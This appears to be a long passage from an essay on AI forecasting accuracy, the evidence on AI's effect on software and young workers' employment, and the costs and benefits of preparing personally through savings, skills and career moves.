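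The survey caused some of the revenue error because the starting figure it gave was several months old. Epoch calculates that someone who knew the correct figure and expected revenue to triple would have predicted about $19 billion, which is still far too low. Respondents underestimated revenue even though half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

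A narrower version of the pattern might still hold. Amodei and *AI 2027* overestimated how much of the work AI would take over, while the survey's forecasters underestimated how much customers would pay for partial help. These errors are compatible because a tool that does half of an expensive job is worth a lot of money. But this pattern rests on very few forecasts, and I don't expect it to hold reliably.

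In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra also checked ten other predictions from January. She had given five of them an 80% chance of coming true by the end of the year and the other five a 20% chance, so about five of the ten should come true if those probabilities were right. By mid-August three or four had, including that AI would solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. AI was nowhere near organizing a wedding, and she couldn't tell whether it had organized a child's birthday party.

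She concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. But if successes come evenly through the year, she should have expected about three by then, so the difference is at most one task. The contrast between mathematics and party planning does fit Patel's summary.

Many of the forecasts that proved too slow were also wrong for the same reason. Cotra, METR's staff, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts and Greenblatt all made theirs before or during the burst of progress in the winter of 2025–26, so their errors are closer to one shared error than to four independent ones. Someone checking the record in August 2025 would have concluded that forecasts tended to be too early, because Greenblatt and Kokotajlo were both moving their dates later at the time.

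### How far a date moves in a year

Between January and November 2026, Kokotajlo's date for the automated coder moved about two years earlier, from late 2029 to 2027, assuming that coding is automated before research. About a year and a half of that change came in his April update with colleagues.

His date for AGI had moved at least as far in the other direction in the first eight months of 2025. Lifland told AXRP that the dates in *AI 2027* were similar to Kokotajlo's median when the group started writing, but not by the time it came out.

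Newspapers made the change look bigger than it was. The AI Futures Project complains that several compared the single year Kokotajlo once thought most likely with newer medians. The most likely year usually comes before the median in these forecasts, because AI could take decades longer than expected but can't arrive in the past. Some newspapers also presented a date calculated from Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view.

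A forecaster's median date can move a lot after a fairly small change in their probabilities. In August 2025, Greenblatt gave full automation of AI research a 15% chance by the start of 2029 and a 45% chance by the start of 2033, an average increase of about 7.5 percentage points a year. If new evidence raised his probability by ten points at every date, his median would move more than a year earlier. A probability for a particular year is therefore more informative than a median date alone.

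Forecasters should revise their forecasts when they learn something new, and publishing the revisions lets others see how uncertain the dates are. But if a few new models or a single report can move a date this far, a forecast of "mid-2028" could easily be a year or two off even if the method behind it is sound. Nobody can correct for this in advance, since a forecaster who knew the direction of the next revision would already have made it. Amodei gave a similar margin when he looked back on his own predictions in an interview with Patel, saying progress had gone about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two".

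## What has happened to software jobs so far

An accurate forecast of AI's coding ability wouldn't be enough to predict how many programmers firms will employ. AI has become far better at coding since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but the number of programmers in the United States has kept growing, at a much slower rate than before. People in their early twenties have had the most trouble finding work, and economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

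### How cheaper software can create jobs

Suppose customers buy 1,000 software features a year and each one takes an engineer ten days. At 200 working days a year, that is enough work for 50 engineers. AI then cuts the time to five days, and competition between firms halves the price. If customers still want only 1,000 features, 25 engineers can build them all. But customers will probably buy more at the lower price, because some projects that used to cost too much are now worth doing.

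The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. If it is constant, halving the price multiplies purchases by 2 to the power ε, while each feature needs half as much work:

$$\frac{\text{engineers after}}{\text{engineers before}}=2^{\varepsilon}\times\frac{1}{2}=2^{\varepsilon-1}$$

| Elasticity | Features bought | Engineers needed |
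|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1,000 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 1,410 | 35 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 2,830 | 71 |

Agents also cost money. If running them adds the equivalent of two days' pay to the cost of each feature, the price falls by only 30%. With an elasticity of one, customers would then buy about 1,430 features, enough work for 36 engineers. The elasticity would have to be about 1.9 to keep all 50 engineers employed.

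Nobody knows how strongly demand for software will respond to AI. *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), by the US Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto, suggests that a strong response is more likely in the long run, because businesses need time to develop new products. Employment could therefore fall at first and recover later.

Which part of the work AI does also matters. If AI writes the code but people still have to decide what to build and review the result, the remaining work suits experienced engineers better than beginners, who usually learn the job by writing simpler code. A firm could employ more engineers in total and still hire fewer beginners.

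### Programmers as a whole

Crane and Soto counted US workers in occupations where programming is an important skill. These occupations make up about 3.7% of all workers. Before ChatGPT's release, employment in them grew by about 4.9% a year, compared with 1.3% for private employment as a whole. Since then it has grown by only about 1% a year.

Growth in the number of programmers has slowed by about three percentage points a year, even after allowing for changes in the size of the industries that employ them. Crane and Soto measured this against the number of programmers there would be if every industry had kept the same share of them on its staff as it grew or shrank. Three years of this slowdown would leave about 9% fewer programmers than there would otherwise have been, though some of the people who would have been programmers may have found good jobs in other occupations.

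Few firms seem to have done this by laying people off. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that layoffs are expensive and that the firm loses employees who know enough about the business to use AI well. A firm can instead choose not to replace people who leave. If 10% of its engineers leave each year and it hires nobody, its engineering staff shrinks by 27% in three years.

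Layoffs that firms attribute to AI are therefore a poor measure of its effect, because they exclude unfilled vacancies and include cuts that firms would have made anyway. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a Stanford policy brief, suggests that some companies that blame AI are actually freeing up cash to invest in it or shedding people they over-hired during the pandemic. Technology layoffs are also at their lowest level since late 2024, according to Boston 25 News' *Forecast*, which summarises a report by the staffing company Toptal.

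### Job advertisements

Developer job postings have started to recover. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that US software postings had risen by almost 15% since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, while postings overall had fallen by 7%. We would expect this if cheaper software were increasing demand for developers, but the rise started from a very low level. In June 2026, software postings were still 27.5% below their February 2020 level, having regained only about a quarter of what they had lost.

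Employers can advertise fewer programming jobs than in 2020 even if they now employ more programmers. They advertise when they expand or need to replace someone, and Americans have been changing jobs at an unusually low rate, so employers have had fewer people to replace.

Beginners have gained the least from the recovery. Senior roles made up 71% of the increase in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026. Jobs with AI in the title made up 37%, and some jobs are in both groups. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 47% of software postings in April mentioned AI. A separate report by Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) found that advertised pay for software jobs rose just 2.1% in the year to December 2025, so employers don't seem to have been competing very hard for developers.

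The recovery isn't worldwide, either. Business Today's *Banking jobs jump 52%, software jobs fall 12%* reports that software postings in India fell 12% over three months in autumn 2026, the largest fall of any occupation Indeed tracks there, while postings rose in nearly 80% of occupations. Three months is too short to show whether AI is responsible.

### Workers in their early twenties

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) presents the best-known evidence that AI is already affecting jobs. It uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million US workers a month, and sorts occupations into five groups by how much of their work AI could affect.

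Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the others. The gap was 15% in July 2025.

The 19% is a gap between two groups of occupations, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. It covers bookkeepers, receptionists and customer service staff as well as developers. For young developers alone, Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports a 20% fall in employment.

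Employment of older workers in the exposed occupations has grown, by about 10% for those aged 35 to 49. Young workers have fallen behind because firms hire fewer of them. Those who already have an exposed job have become less likely to leave or lose it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at what people in each occupation ask Claude to do. Youth employment fell most in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over to AI, and they found no similar decline where people mainly use it to help with their own work. This is some of the best evidence that AI is involved, since it's hard to see why another cause would produce the same pattern.

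However, the gap shrinks when the authors compare occupations that employ similar shares of graduates. In one version of the analysis, the difference between the most and least exposed occupations falls from 18 percentage points to 9. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates, such as disrupted education during the pandemic. Or AI may be especially good at what people learn in college, in which case this adjustment removes part of AI's real effect.

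The gap is also much smaller in a national Census Bureau survey. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 2 points between the most and least exposed occupations, with a margin of error that includes zero, compared with 13 points in the payroll data. ADP's clients are larger than the average firm, so some young people may have found work at smaller companies. But in professional, information and financial services, which include most software companies, the two sources nearly agree, at 21 and 23 points. The payroll data may therefore exaggerate the problem for young people in general, but not by much for young developers.

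### Remote work

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that working from home caused most of the decline in hiring of beginners that economists have blamed on AI. Beginners need supervision and learn a lot from sitting near experienced colleagues. If everyone works from home, supervising beginners costs more and they learn more slowly, so firms have less reason to hire them.

One study examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Considered separately, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work predict almost the same fall in the junior share of new hires. In both cases, the fall by 2025 is about five percentage points larger in occupations well above average exposure than in those well below it. When the study includes both in the same analysis, the effect of remote work remains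 and that of AI mostly disappears. Firms and regions that actually advertised more remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also hired relatively fewer juniors afterwards.

The Harvard economist David Deming told OPB (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release, which suggests that AI did not start the decline. Joshua Mask (2026), an economist at Temple University, found that new workers earn less in occupations exposed to remote work, but found no consistent negative effect of exposure to AI.

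Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't reproduce Lambert and Schindler's result in their own payroll data, where exposure to AI still predicts a fall in the junior share of hiring after they account for remote work. Young people have also lost ground in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, which remote work can't easily explain.

AI and remote work are hard to separate as causes because they affect many of the same occupations. Lambert and Schindler report a rank correlation of 0.77 between exposure to AI and exposure to remote work, and software developers rank near the top on both. Comparing occupations therefore can't show how much each has hurt developers.

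The measures of exposure are also rough. Crane and Soto compared a widely used measure, which Lambert and Schindler also use, with one based on records of what people ask Claude to do. Only about half of the workers in the most exposed fifth on one measure were also in the most exposed fifth on the other. Errors in measuring exposure tend to make its effect look smaller than it is. Lambert and Schindler simulated such errors and concluded that they would have to be implausibly large to explain their result.

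In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, Deming argues that remote work made junior jobs easier to give to AI by splitting them into separate computer tasks. If so, there may be no clear answer to how much of the harm to those jobs came from remote work and how much from AI.

Lambert and Schindler's study is a good reason to doubt that AI caused the whole decline, especially the part that began in 2022. It can't rule out a growing effect since then, because its data end in 2025. The authors say that their results don't exclude strong effects of AI on the labour market.

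### Interest rates and over-hiring

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, which made it more expensive for firms to borrow and expand. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates hardly changes their result. The gap has also kept widening since rates peaked. But they measured this sensitivity with data from before 2020, and the measure works best for industries that produce goods, such as construction, so it may miss much of what higher rates did to software companies.

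Crane and Soto's adjustment for industry growth helps rule out the possibility that higher rates made software companies shrink evenly, because programmers would then have kept their share of the staff, and they didn't. Higher rates could still be responsible if companies responded by cancelling new projects, which employ a lot of programmers, while keeping their sales and support staff.

Over-hiring during the pandemic can explain some of the decline but probably not all of it. Youth employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020 and has fallen by about 30 points since. The fall had cancelled the earlier rise by late 2022, and the other 17 points came afterwards.

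The result also holds when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms or computer occupations, so over-hiring by technology companies can't explain the gap in the rest of the economy. It could still explain part of the gap among developers, since this test leaves them out. The same is true of a 2022 change in US tax law that stopped firms from immediately deducting the full cost of developing software.

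Young people have also had more trouble finding work in general. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has risen over three years for young workers with and without degrees. SIEPR puts unemployment among recent graduates at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. Employ America adds that graduates' advantage over other workers began shrinking in the 2010s, long before they had to compete with AI.

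Most plausibly, other causes started the decline and AI has added to it more recently. SIEPR reports that when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for more of the rival explanations in an earlier version of their work, the fall in entry-level employment became noticeable only in 2024. By then, AI could do much more of a junior employee's work than in 2022.

### How many firms use AI

The Census Bureau regularly asks US firms whether they use AI. The share saying yes was 3.7% in September 2023, according to Employ America, and about 20% in 2026, according to SIEPR. Part of the increase comes from a change in the question, which covered only AI used to produce goods or services until November 2025 and now covers any use.

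The survey counts every firm equally, so a bakery with five employees counts as much as a bank with 50,000. Surveys of workers give higher figures, with over 40% saying they use AI at work. In the Census survey, only 5% of firms report that AI has affected their employment, and as many of those have gained jobs as have lost them.

Slow adoption of AI protects developers less than it protects most workers, because developers were among the first to use it. Crane and Soto note that computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4% of US workers but more than a third of requests to Claude, and nearly all of those requests are about programming.

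### The next three years

If these trends continued for three years, the United States would have about 3% more programmers than now. The gap for people aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs would grow from 19% to a little over 30%. Experienced developers would mostly keep their jobs, but beginners would find it even harder to get a first one. Higher interest rates could also weaken hiring, regardless of AI. KSL's *Job postings jumped sharply in September* reports that rates have risen again since the summer.

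These projections are reliable only if AI continues to affect jobs in much the same way as before. The economist Jed Kolko told Good Morning America that the studies are "collectively inconclusive" and of limited value for prediction, because the jobs at risk will change as the technology does.

Most of the data also come from a time when AI was much less capable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' figures cover 43 months, and for the first 27 of those, no model had a 50% time horizon as long as an hour on METR's tests. Claude Opus 4.6, which has a horizon of about 12 hours, came out only four months before the data end, so firms had little time to change their hiring plans.

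Even a long record of rising employment would be weak evidence against sudden automation. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 1.5, cutting the work on each feature from ten days to five raises employment from 50 engineers to 71. If the work and the price halve again, employment rises to 100. But if AI then learns to do the remaining two and a half days of work, the firms need no engineers, however many features their customers buy. We would expect the workforce to be growing now whether AI automates coding in 2028 or never does.

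Real firms would take longer to react than the ones in this example. So far they have responded by hiring fewer people rather than laying off staff, and they may well do the same if AI starts to replace experienced engineers. The first sign would then be fewer job ads for senior developers, which were still increasing in the year to May 2026.

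## The case for preparing now

If firms respond to AI mainly by hiring fewer people, an employed programmer may see little sign of trouble until they need a new job. By then it could be too late to save much money or learn new skills. The argument for preparing now has three premises: there is a substantial chance of rapid change within about three years, some useful preparations take longer than the warning people will get, and some of those preparations are also cheap and easy to undo. People should therefore begin the cheap, easily undone ones now.

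Preparing now can make sense even if rapid change is less likely than not. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How to Draft a Low-Cost AGI-Proof Plan* argues that a quick plan takes little effort and could help enormously, but that changing everything because of an uncertain prediction would be a terrible idea.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a preparation brings a net gain of *B* if change is fast and a net cost of *C* if change is slow. If *p* is the probability of fast change, the expected gain is *pB* and the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. The gain is larger when

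$$p>\frac{C}{B+C}$$

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. Suppose an evening course leaves someone 2 units worse off if change is slow and 20 better off if it is fast. It is worth taking if *p* is above 2/22, or about 9%. Quitting a good job to retrain might leave them 50 worse off if change is slow and 20 better off if it is fast, so *p* would have to be above 50/70, or about 71%. The units don't matter because the result depends only on the ratio of *C* to *B*.

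Published forecasts mostly fall between these two thresholds:

| Forecaster | Event | Probability | Above 9%? | Above 71%? |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive work before 2028 | 35–65% | Yes | No |
| Clark | AI builds its successor without people by the end of 2028 | About 60% | Yes | No |
| Halstead | Automated coder by January 2030 | 60% | Yes | No |
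| Greenblatt | AI can do all AI research by the start of 2029 | Just under 30% | Yes | No |
| AI forecasting experts | AI soon makes six years of progress in two | 20% | Yes | No |
| Superforecasters | AI soon makes six years of progress in two | 8% | No | No |

Someone can therefore be quite sceptical of the fast forecasts and still find the evening course worthwhile. Even people who expect very fast progress don't give probabilities high enough to justify the expensive step.

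These forecasts are about AI, but the rule depends on the probability that a particular person's work will change in time for the preparation to help. Someone who thinks an automated coder has a 30% chance of arriving would also need to think it at least 30% likely to affect their own job within the period, since 30% of 30% is 9%. If they gave its arrival a 60% chance, a 15% chance of it affecting their job would be enough. Their job could also change without full automation, as may already have happened to some beginners, and this raises the probability.

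Many cheap preparations can add up to an expensive plan. *What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* (2026), a LessWrong guide written with Claude's help, admits that the argument for cheap preparation "can justify almost anything if you let it". Each preparation also tends to make the next less valuable. If a second course costs 2 but adds only 5 to what the first one gained, its break-even probability is 29% instead of 9%. The guide therefore sets a stricter test, that every step should be worth taking even if nothing transformative happens for 15 years. Nobody needs a forecast to justify a step that passes this test.

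### How much warning people would get

The break-even rule compares acting now with never acting. If a person could take the same step next year and lose nothing, they should probably wait, because they would know more by then. The argument for starting now therefore depends on how long the preparation takes and how quickly AI could take over the work.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives an example of how short the warning could be. Suppose AI can do 0.5% of a job and that share grows eightfold a year, about as fast as he thinks time horizons may be growing. After one year AI can do 4% of the job, which is noticeable but not very important. After two years it can do 32%, and during the third year it becomes able to do the whole job. Someone who starts preparing at 4% has about 19 months before that happens, while someone who waits until 32% has less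 than seven.

This is probably too pessimistic about how much warning experienced engineers will get. The share of a job that AI can do needn't grow as fast as its time horizon, since the remaining work may be harder or require more reliability. OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own work hardly grew between March and October 2026. Firms also take time to act on what AI can do. But for young people seeking their first programming job, the warning has arguably already come.

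*What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* estimates that people can build financial resilience in months and learn new skills in a year or two, but that relationships take longer. Months is optimistic for many savers. The table shows how long it takes to save six months' spending, starting from nothing and ignoring interest, and how much a person could save in 19 months:

| Share of take-home pay saved | Time to save six months' spending | Saved after 19 months |
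|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 54 months | 2.1 months' spending |
| 20% | 24 months | 4.8 months' spending |
| 30% | 14 months | 8.1 months' spending |

Someone who can save only 10% of their pay has much more reason to start now than someone who can save 30%, who could wait for clearer signs.

Some preparations take too long to help if change is fast. A four-year course that begins in early 2027 ends in 2031, after the dates in most of the fast forecasts, so its value depends mainly on change being slower. An unfinished qualification may be worth very little, whereas half a cash reserve still pays for half as many months. The lead-time argument for preparing now is strongest for steps that take between a few months and two years, or that help before they are complete.

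If AI automates programming first, people outside software may get more warning, because they can see how it affects programmers before it reaches their own work. This doesn't apply to everyone, since employment of young people has also fallen in some other occupations exposed to AI, such as customer service.

### Shumer's essay

The most widely read appeal to prepare is Matt Shumer's "Something Big Is Happening", which he posted on X on 10 February 2026. Two days later it had 73 million views by X's count, according to *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn’t Trying to Scare You* (2026), which warns that these counts aren't always reliable. Fortune published a shorter version on 11 February as *Something big is happening in AI* (2026).

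Shumer compares early 2026 to February 2020, when few people realised how much COVID was about to change their lives. He writes that he is no longer needed for the technical part of his job. By his account, he tells the AI what app he wants, leaves his computer for four hours and returns to find the app finished, tested and usually perfect. He expects people in law, finance, medicine and other office work to have a similar experience, and cites AI developers who think this will take one to five years.

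Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, objects that Shumer's evidence is almost entirely personal. He also rejects the comparison with COVID, because the virus spread whatever institutions did, while AI has to get through regulation, purchasing decisions, liability questions and slow-moving organisations. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, agree that AI can now do complex, time-consuming tasks at record speed, but call the essay's tone and other conclusions irresponsible.

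Shumer's experience was not typical, even at an AI company. In March 2026, OpenAI's agents seldom completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours unless somebody helped them. The comparison isn't exact, because his four hours are the AI's working time, not a person's, and building a new app is easier than changing a large existing system. He also claims that if AI "even kind of works" on something today, it will almost certainly do it nearly perfectly in six months. OpenAI's agents improved quickly in the seven months after March, but in October they still completed fewer than half of even the two-to-four-hour tasks on their own.

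He also has a financial interest in AI. He runs OthersideAI, which sells an AI writing tool called HyperWrite, and invests in AI companies. In the essay, he mentions his work and investments and invites readers to follow him on X for his tests of new models. His financial interest is a reason to discount his account of what AI can do. It matters less for his advice to build up savings and be careful about new debt, which earns him nothing and would be sensible even if he is wrong about the speed of change.

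### Todd's advice

Todd gave his advice while promoting a new careers book, in an interview that Qureshi (2026) recorded for 80,000 Hours on 7 May. He considers three scenarios. In the fastest, AI companies automate AI research within a couple of years, and AGI follows, perhaps between 2028 and 2030. In the second, bottlenecks delay that automation until the early 2030s. In the third, computing power becomes too expensive to keep increasing, and progress levels off, possibly for several decades.

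Todd recommends urgency but thinks most people shouldn't plan as if it were "three years or nothing". A new student can do little in the fastest scenario but would benefit from several years of experience in the second scenario. Someone already established gains less from further training and can concentrate on the fastest scenario. Todd is mainly discussing how to help society handle AI, which 80,000 Hours wants more people to do, but someone worried about their own income has to prepare for the fastest scenario even if they can't influence it.

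Todd's advice about income has changed in emphasis. Todd (2024), in *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?*, considered large savings critical because he predicted that wages would collapse. Todd (2025), in *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)*, stressed that average wages would rise before they fell, because AI makes the skills it lacks more valuable. In 2026 he warned people not to leave a valuable job too early and miss that rise.

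His example is the bank teller. 80,000 Hours' *How not to lose your job to AI* reports that cash machines reduced the number of tellers per branch from 21 to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the total number of tellers rose for another 20 years. It fell only after customers moved to online banking. A teller who quit when the first machines arrived could have given up many years of work. But AI is improving much faster than cash machines did, so programmers can't count on anything like 20 years.

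Todd looks for skills that:

- AI will struggle to take over completely
- become more useful as AI improves
- produce things people would buy much more of if they were cheaper
- are hard for other workers to learn.

Software engineering does well on the second and third of these but worse on the first, since computers can check so much of the work. SuperDataScience's *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era* (2026) summarises his view that people should keep moving to whatever bottleneck AI can't yet clear. That could mean changing direction several times in a career, which is easier for someone with savings and few fixed expenses.

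### Learning to direct agents

Shumer recommends spending an hour a day for six months getting AI to do new things, using the best model available on a $20-a-month plan. The subscription costs $120 in total, and the practice takes about 180 hours, which is more than a month of full-time work. A programmer who can practise on their employer's projects gives up very little, but someone who has to practise in the evenings gives up a significant amount of free time.

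The useful skills for a programmer are describing a task precisely, running several agents at once and finding mistakes in their work. Todd says engineers now produce so much code with agents that they can't review it quickly enough, which makes people who can review it well more valuable.

Employers seem to want people who can use AI, since nearly half of US software job ads mention it. But an ad can mention AI without offering more money for it, and advertised software pay rose little in 2025. There is no good evidence yet that six months of practice makes somebody more likely to get or keep a job. METR's 2025 trial found that experienced developers could believe AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. Someone practising can check for this by timing themselves on a few similar tasks with and without AI, including the time spent fixing the AI's mistakes.

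Skill at directing agents may not be an advantage for long. Shumer himself says the advantage will disappear once everybody learns to use AI. Todd describes a similar change in London, where taxi drivers once had to memorise the city's roads. Ride-hailing apps made it much easier to become a driver, and three times as many people now drive for a living, for about 20% less pay. Learning to direct agents may therefore help programmers keep up with others more than it helps them get ahead.

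Students also need to learn to judge code that an agent could write for them. *What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* recommends doing the work first, then studying how the AI's version differs. It cites studies in which endoscopists who routinely used AI performed worse without it and law students who used chatbots made more critical errors. These studies didn't involve programmers, but students who have never had to debug their own code will probably struggle to find bugs in an agent's code.

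People outside software can start by trying AI on their own work. Shumer suggests that a lawyer ask AI to find every clause in a contract that could hurt the client. A contract the lawyer has already reviewed would be a good first test, since they would notice what the AI missed. Someone who finds that AI isn't useful for their job yet can cancel the subscription and try again in six months.

### Moving toward work that is hard to check

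Because AI improves fastest at tasks that are easy to check, *What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* recommends spending more time on work such as deciding what the problem is, choosing between imperfect options and dealing with office politics. A programmer could offer to talk to customers, help decide what to build or take responsibility for keeping a system running. Doing this within an existing job carries little risk, and the programmer can stop if they dislike it. Changing employers or professions is a bigger sacrifice, so it takes a higher probability that the forecasts are right to justify it.

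Todd uses radiologists to show why a mixed job can be safer. AI is good at reading scans, but he says radiologists spend only about a third of their time on that. Even if AI reduced this time to nothing, a radiologist could do at most 50% more work. A programmer who spends two-thirds of their time writing code could do three times as much, and the employer would need far more work to keep everybody busy. According to Todd, US radiologists still earn around $500,000 a year on average, and their numbers have grown.

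The evidence from software is weaker. Senior developers, who do more of the work that is hard to check, have fared better than beginners, which fits the advice. But they also have years of experience, which a junior programmer can't get just by attending more meetings with customers. None of the job figures compares people who changed the kind of work they do with similar people who didn't.

OpenAI's results also show that hard-to-check work isn't always hard for AI. Its agents did much better at communication and analysis than at writing code for the systems that run finished models. The AI classifier that judged the results may have rated writing too highly, since writing can't be tested like code. Still, a programmer who moves from difficult systems code to writing reports might end up more exposed to AI. Before moving, they should try giving an agent some of the new work.

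A student can get similar experience by building something for real users, who will change their minds and complain about problems that no test would catch. Todd advises students who could do well in office jobs against a bigger change, such as training as a plumber instead of a consultant, because the difference in pay is still large. Suppose office pay starts at $80,000 and falls by 5% a year, while plumbing pay starts at $55,000 and rises by 3% a year. The two would be equal after about four and a half years, and the plumber would need about as long again to catch up in total earnings. But if a person already finds the choice close, Todd thinks AI strengthens the case for a skilled physical trade.

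For people outside software, Shumer suggests work that depends on long relationships, physical presence or legal responsibility. *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI*, another LessWrong guide, likewise recommends becoming someone many people like and trust. Neither proves that such work will last, and Shumer says it only gives people more time, but building good working relationships passes the 15-year test anyway.

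### Keeping more cash

The advocates agree most about having some money available. *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* tells people in their thirties or younger that a dollar is usually better spent now than after 2050, but it still endorses an emergency fund. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415* gives the main reason. Even if AI eventually makes society much richer, people in the first industries it affects could go through a very bad period first, and that period could outlast their savings.

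A cash reserve costs little if change is slow, because the person still has the money. Suppose someone keeps $20,000 in cash instead of investments that would earn four percentage points more a year. They give up $800 a year, or $2,400 over three years. If they lose their job, the reserve might save them $12,000 by letting them avoid expensive debt and turn down a badly paid job. The break-even probability of losing their job during those three years is then 2,400/14,400, or about 17%. That includes the risk of an ordinary layoff as well as the risk from AI.

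There is little direct evidence about how much savings help people who lose work to AI, but savings can cover rent whatever caused the job loss. Programmers may need larger savings than usual, because many of them could be looking for work at the same time. Those who hold a lot of their employer's shares could lose savings and salary together. A student with no income can't save much, but can avoid borrowing more than necessary. If AI seems unlikely to affect someone's job soon, they may need only an ordinary emergency fund.

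The first few months of savings are the most valuable, since nearly any job search will use them. Each further month costs as much to hold but is less likely to be needed. If AI permanently replaced programmers, a six-month reserve would only give them time to find other work. *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* says, in a reply to a reader, that most people probably don't have time before AGI to save enough to live on for the rest of their lives.

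## The case against rearranging one's life around the forecasts

A person can take an evening course or build up a few months' savings without changing the rest of their life, but leaving a degree, giving up on a pension or deciding against children is a much bigger step. Some people who advise against such big steps expect very powerful AI within a few years, so their case doesn't depend on the forecasts being wrong.

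The case has three parts. A person's own choices may matter most if AI changes less than expected. The forecast dates change too often to justify a decision that is hard to undo. And nobody knows which skills will keep their value, so people who switch early may switch to the wrong ones.

### Rich, dead or neither

Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pathogens, thinks AI could bring serious changes within two to five years. He plans for this at work, because AI could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. But he writes in *Personal AI Planning* that he mostly ignores it in his personal life. He saves for retirement, books dance gigs a year or more ahead, and raises his children for a world much like the recent past.

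Kaufman thinks extremely capable AI will probably turn out either very well or very badly. His savings will hardly matter if everyone ends up rich or dead, but they will matter a lot if AI is only about as transformative as the internet, so he plans for that outcome.

Suppose *p* is the probability of fast change, and *m* is how much a choice matters in that case compared with a slow one. The share of the choice's importance that comes from slow change is

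$$\frac{1-p}{(1-p)+pm}$$

If fast change has a 60% chance but saving matters only a tenth as much in that case, multiplying each outcome's probability by how much saving matters gives 0.4 for slow change and 0.06 for fast change. Slow change then gets 87% of the weight in a decision about saving. Even if fast change has a 90% chance, slow change still gets 53%.

The result depends heavily on *m*. Slow change carries only 40% of the weight if saving matters equally in both cases, and 25% if saving matters twice as much under fast change. Advocates of preparing worry that saving could matter this much under fast change, because people could lose their wages for years before AI makes society rich, or society could become rich without sharing much of the wealth.

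*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that money would still exist even if AI did most paid work better and more cheaply than people, because prices help trading partners share information. Someone with no wage and no savings could then be in serious trouble, despite the usual hope that governments would pay everyone a basic income or that a superintelligence would end scarcity. A reader of *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* adds that a basic income would probably be lower in countries with no major AI companies to tax.

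The next table splits the 60% chance of fast change into two outcomes. The numbers are again only illustrative.

| Outcome | Probability | Importance of saving | Share of the weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI changes less | 40% | 1 | 45% |
| Everyone is rich or dead | 45% | 0.1 | 5% |
| Years of lost income | 15% | 3 | 50% |

A 15% chance of years without a wage now outweighs a 40% chance of a fairly normal future. This reverses Kaufman's conclusion that he can mostly ignore AI at home. Saving is no less important, but people may need the money sooner, so they should keep more of it accessible.

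People who save in case AI takes their jobs may not need enough for the rest of their lives. In *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, a 2022 discussion, a young doctor in India wrote that he was planning mainly for a long period of unemployment, although he thought it less likely than not. He reasoned that his plans would make no difference if AI killed everyone or solved everything. He expected severe unemployment to last no more than a few years and thought his existing savings would probably cover it.

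Savings could also matter if AI makes everyone rich. One of Kaufman's readers imagines new medical treatments that only some people can afford. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* raises the broader worry that if nobody can get ahead by working and everyone has equally good AI investment advice, all fortunes will grow at the same rate and people will keep the rank they had before.

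*Eleven Practical Ways* doubts that ordinary savers can do much about this. It argues that having $300,000 invested instead of $100,000 would make no measurable difference to anyone's share of the resources of space. That seems right, and it supports Kaufman's low estimate of how much saving matters in the best outcomes. Paying for an early medical treatment is a more realistic worry.

### Decisions that can't follow the dates

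Students can't leave and re-enter a degree each time a forecast changes. Kokotajlo had moved his dates later by August 2025 and earlier again by November 2026, so a student who left university in January 2025 because of his forecast would have had reason first to regret the decision and then to feel vindicated.

Acting too soon does more harm when the decision is hard to undo. The evening course from the break-even example gains 20 units if change is fast and loses 2 if it is slow, while quitting a job to retrain gains 20 or loses 50. In this example, fast change now has a 60% chance, and news within a year will move that to either 80% or 40%, with equal odds. Waiting reduces the gain from 20 to 15.

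| Choice | Expected result of acting now | Expected result of waiting a year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Evening course | +11.2 | +8.2 |
| Quitting to retrain | −8 | +1 |

The person should take the course now and wait before quitting. Waiting lets them quit only if new evidence makes fast change more likely. The course is worth taking either way, so delaying it would only lose them time.

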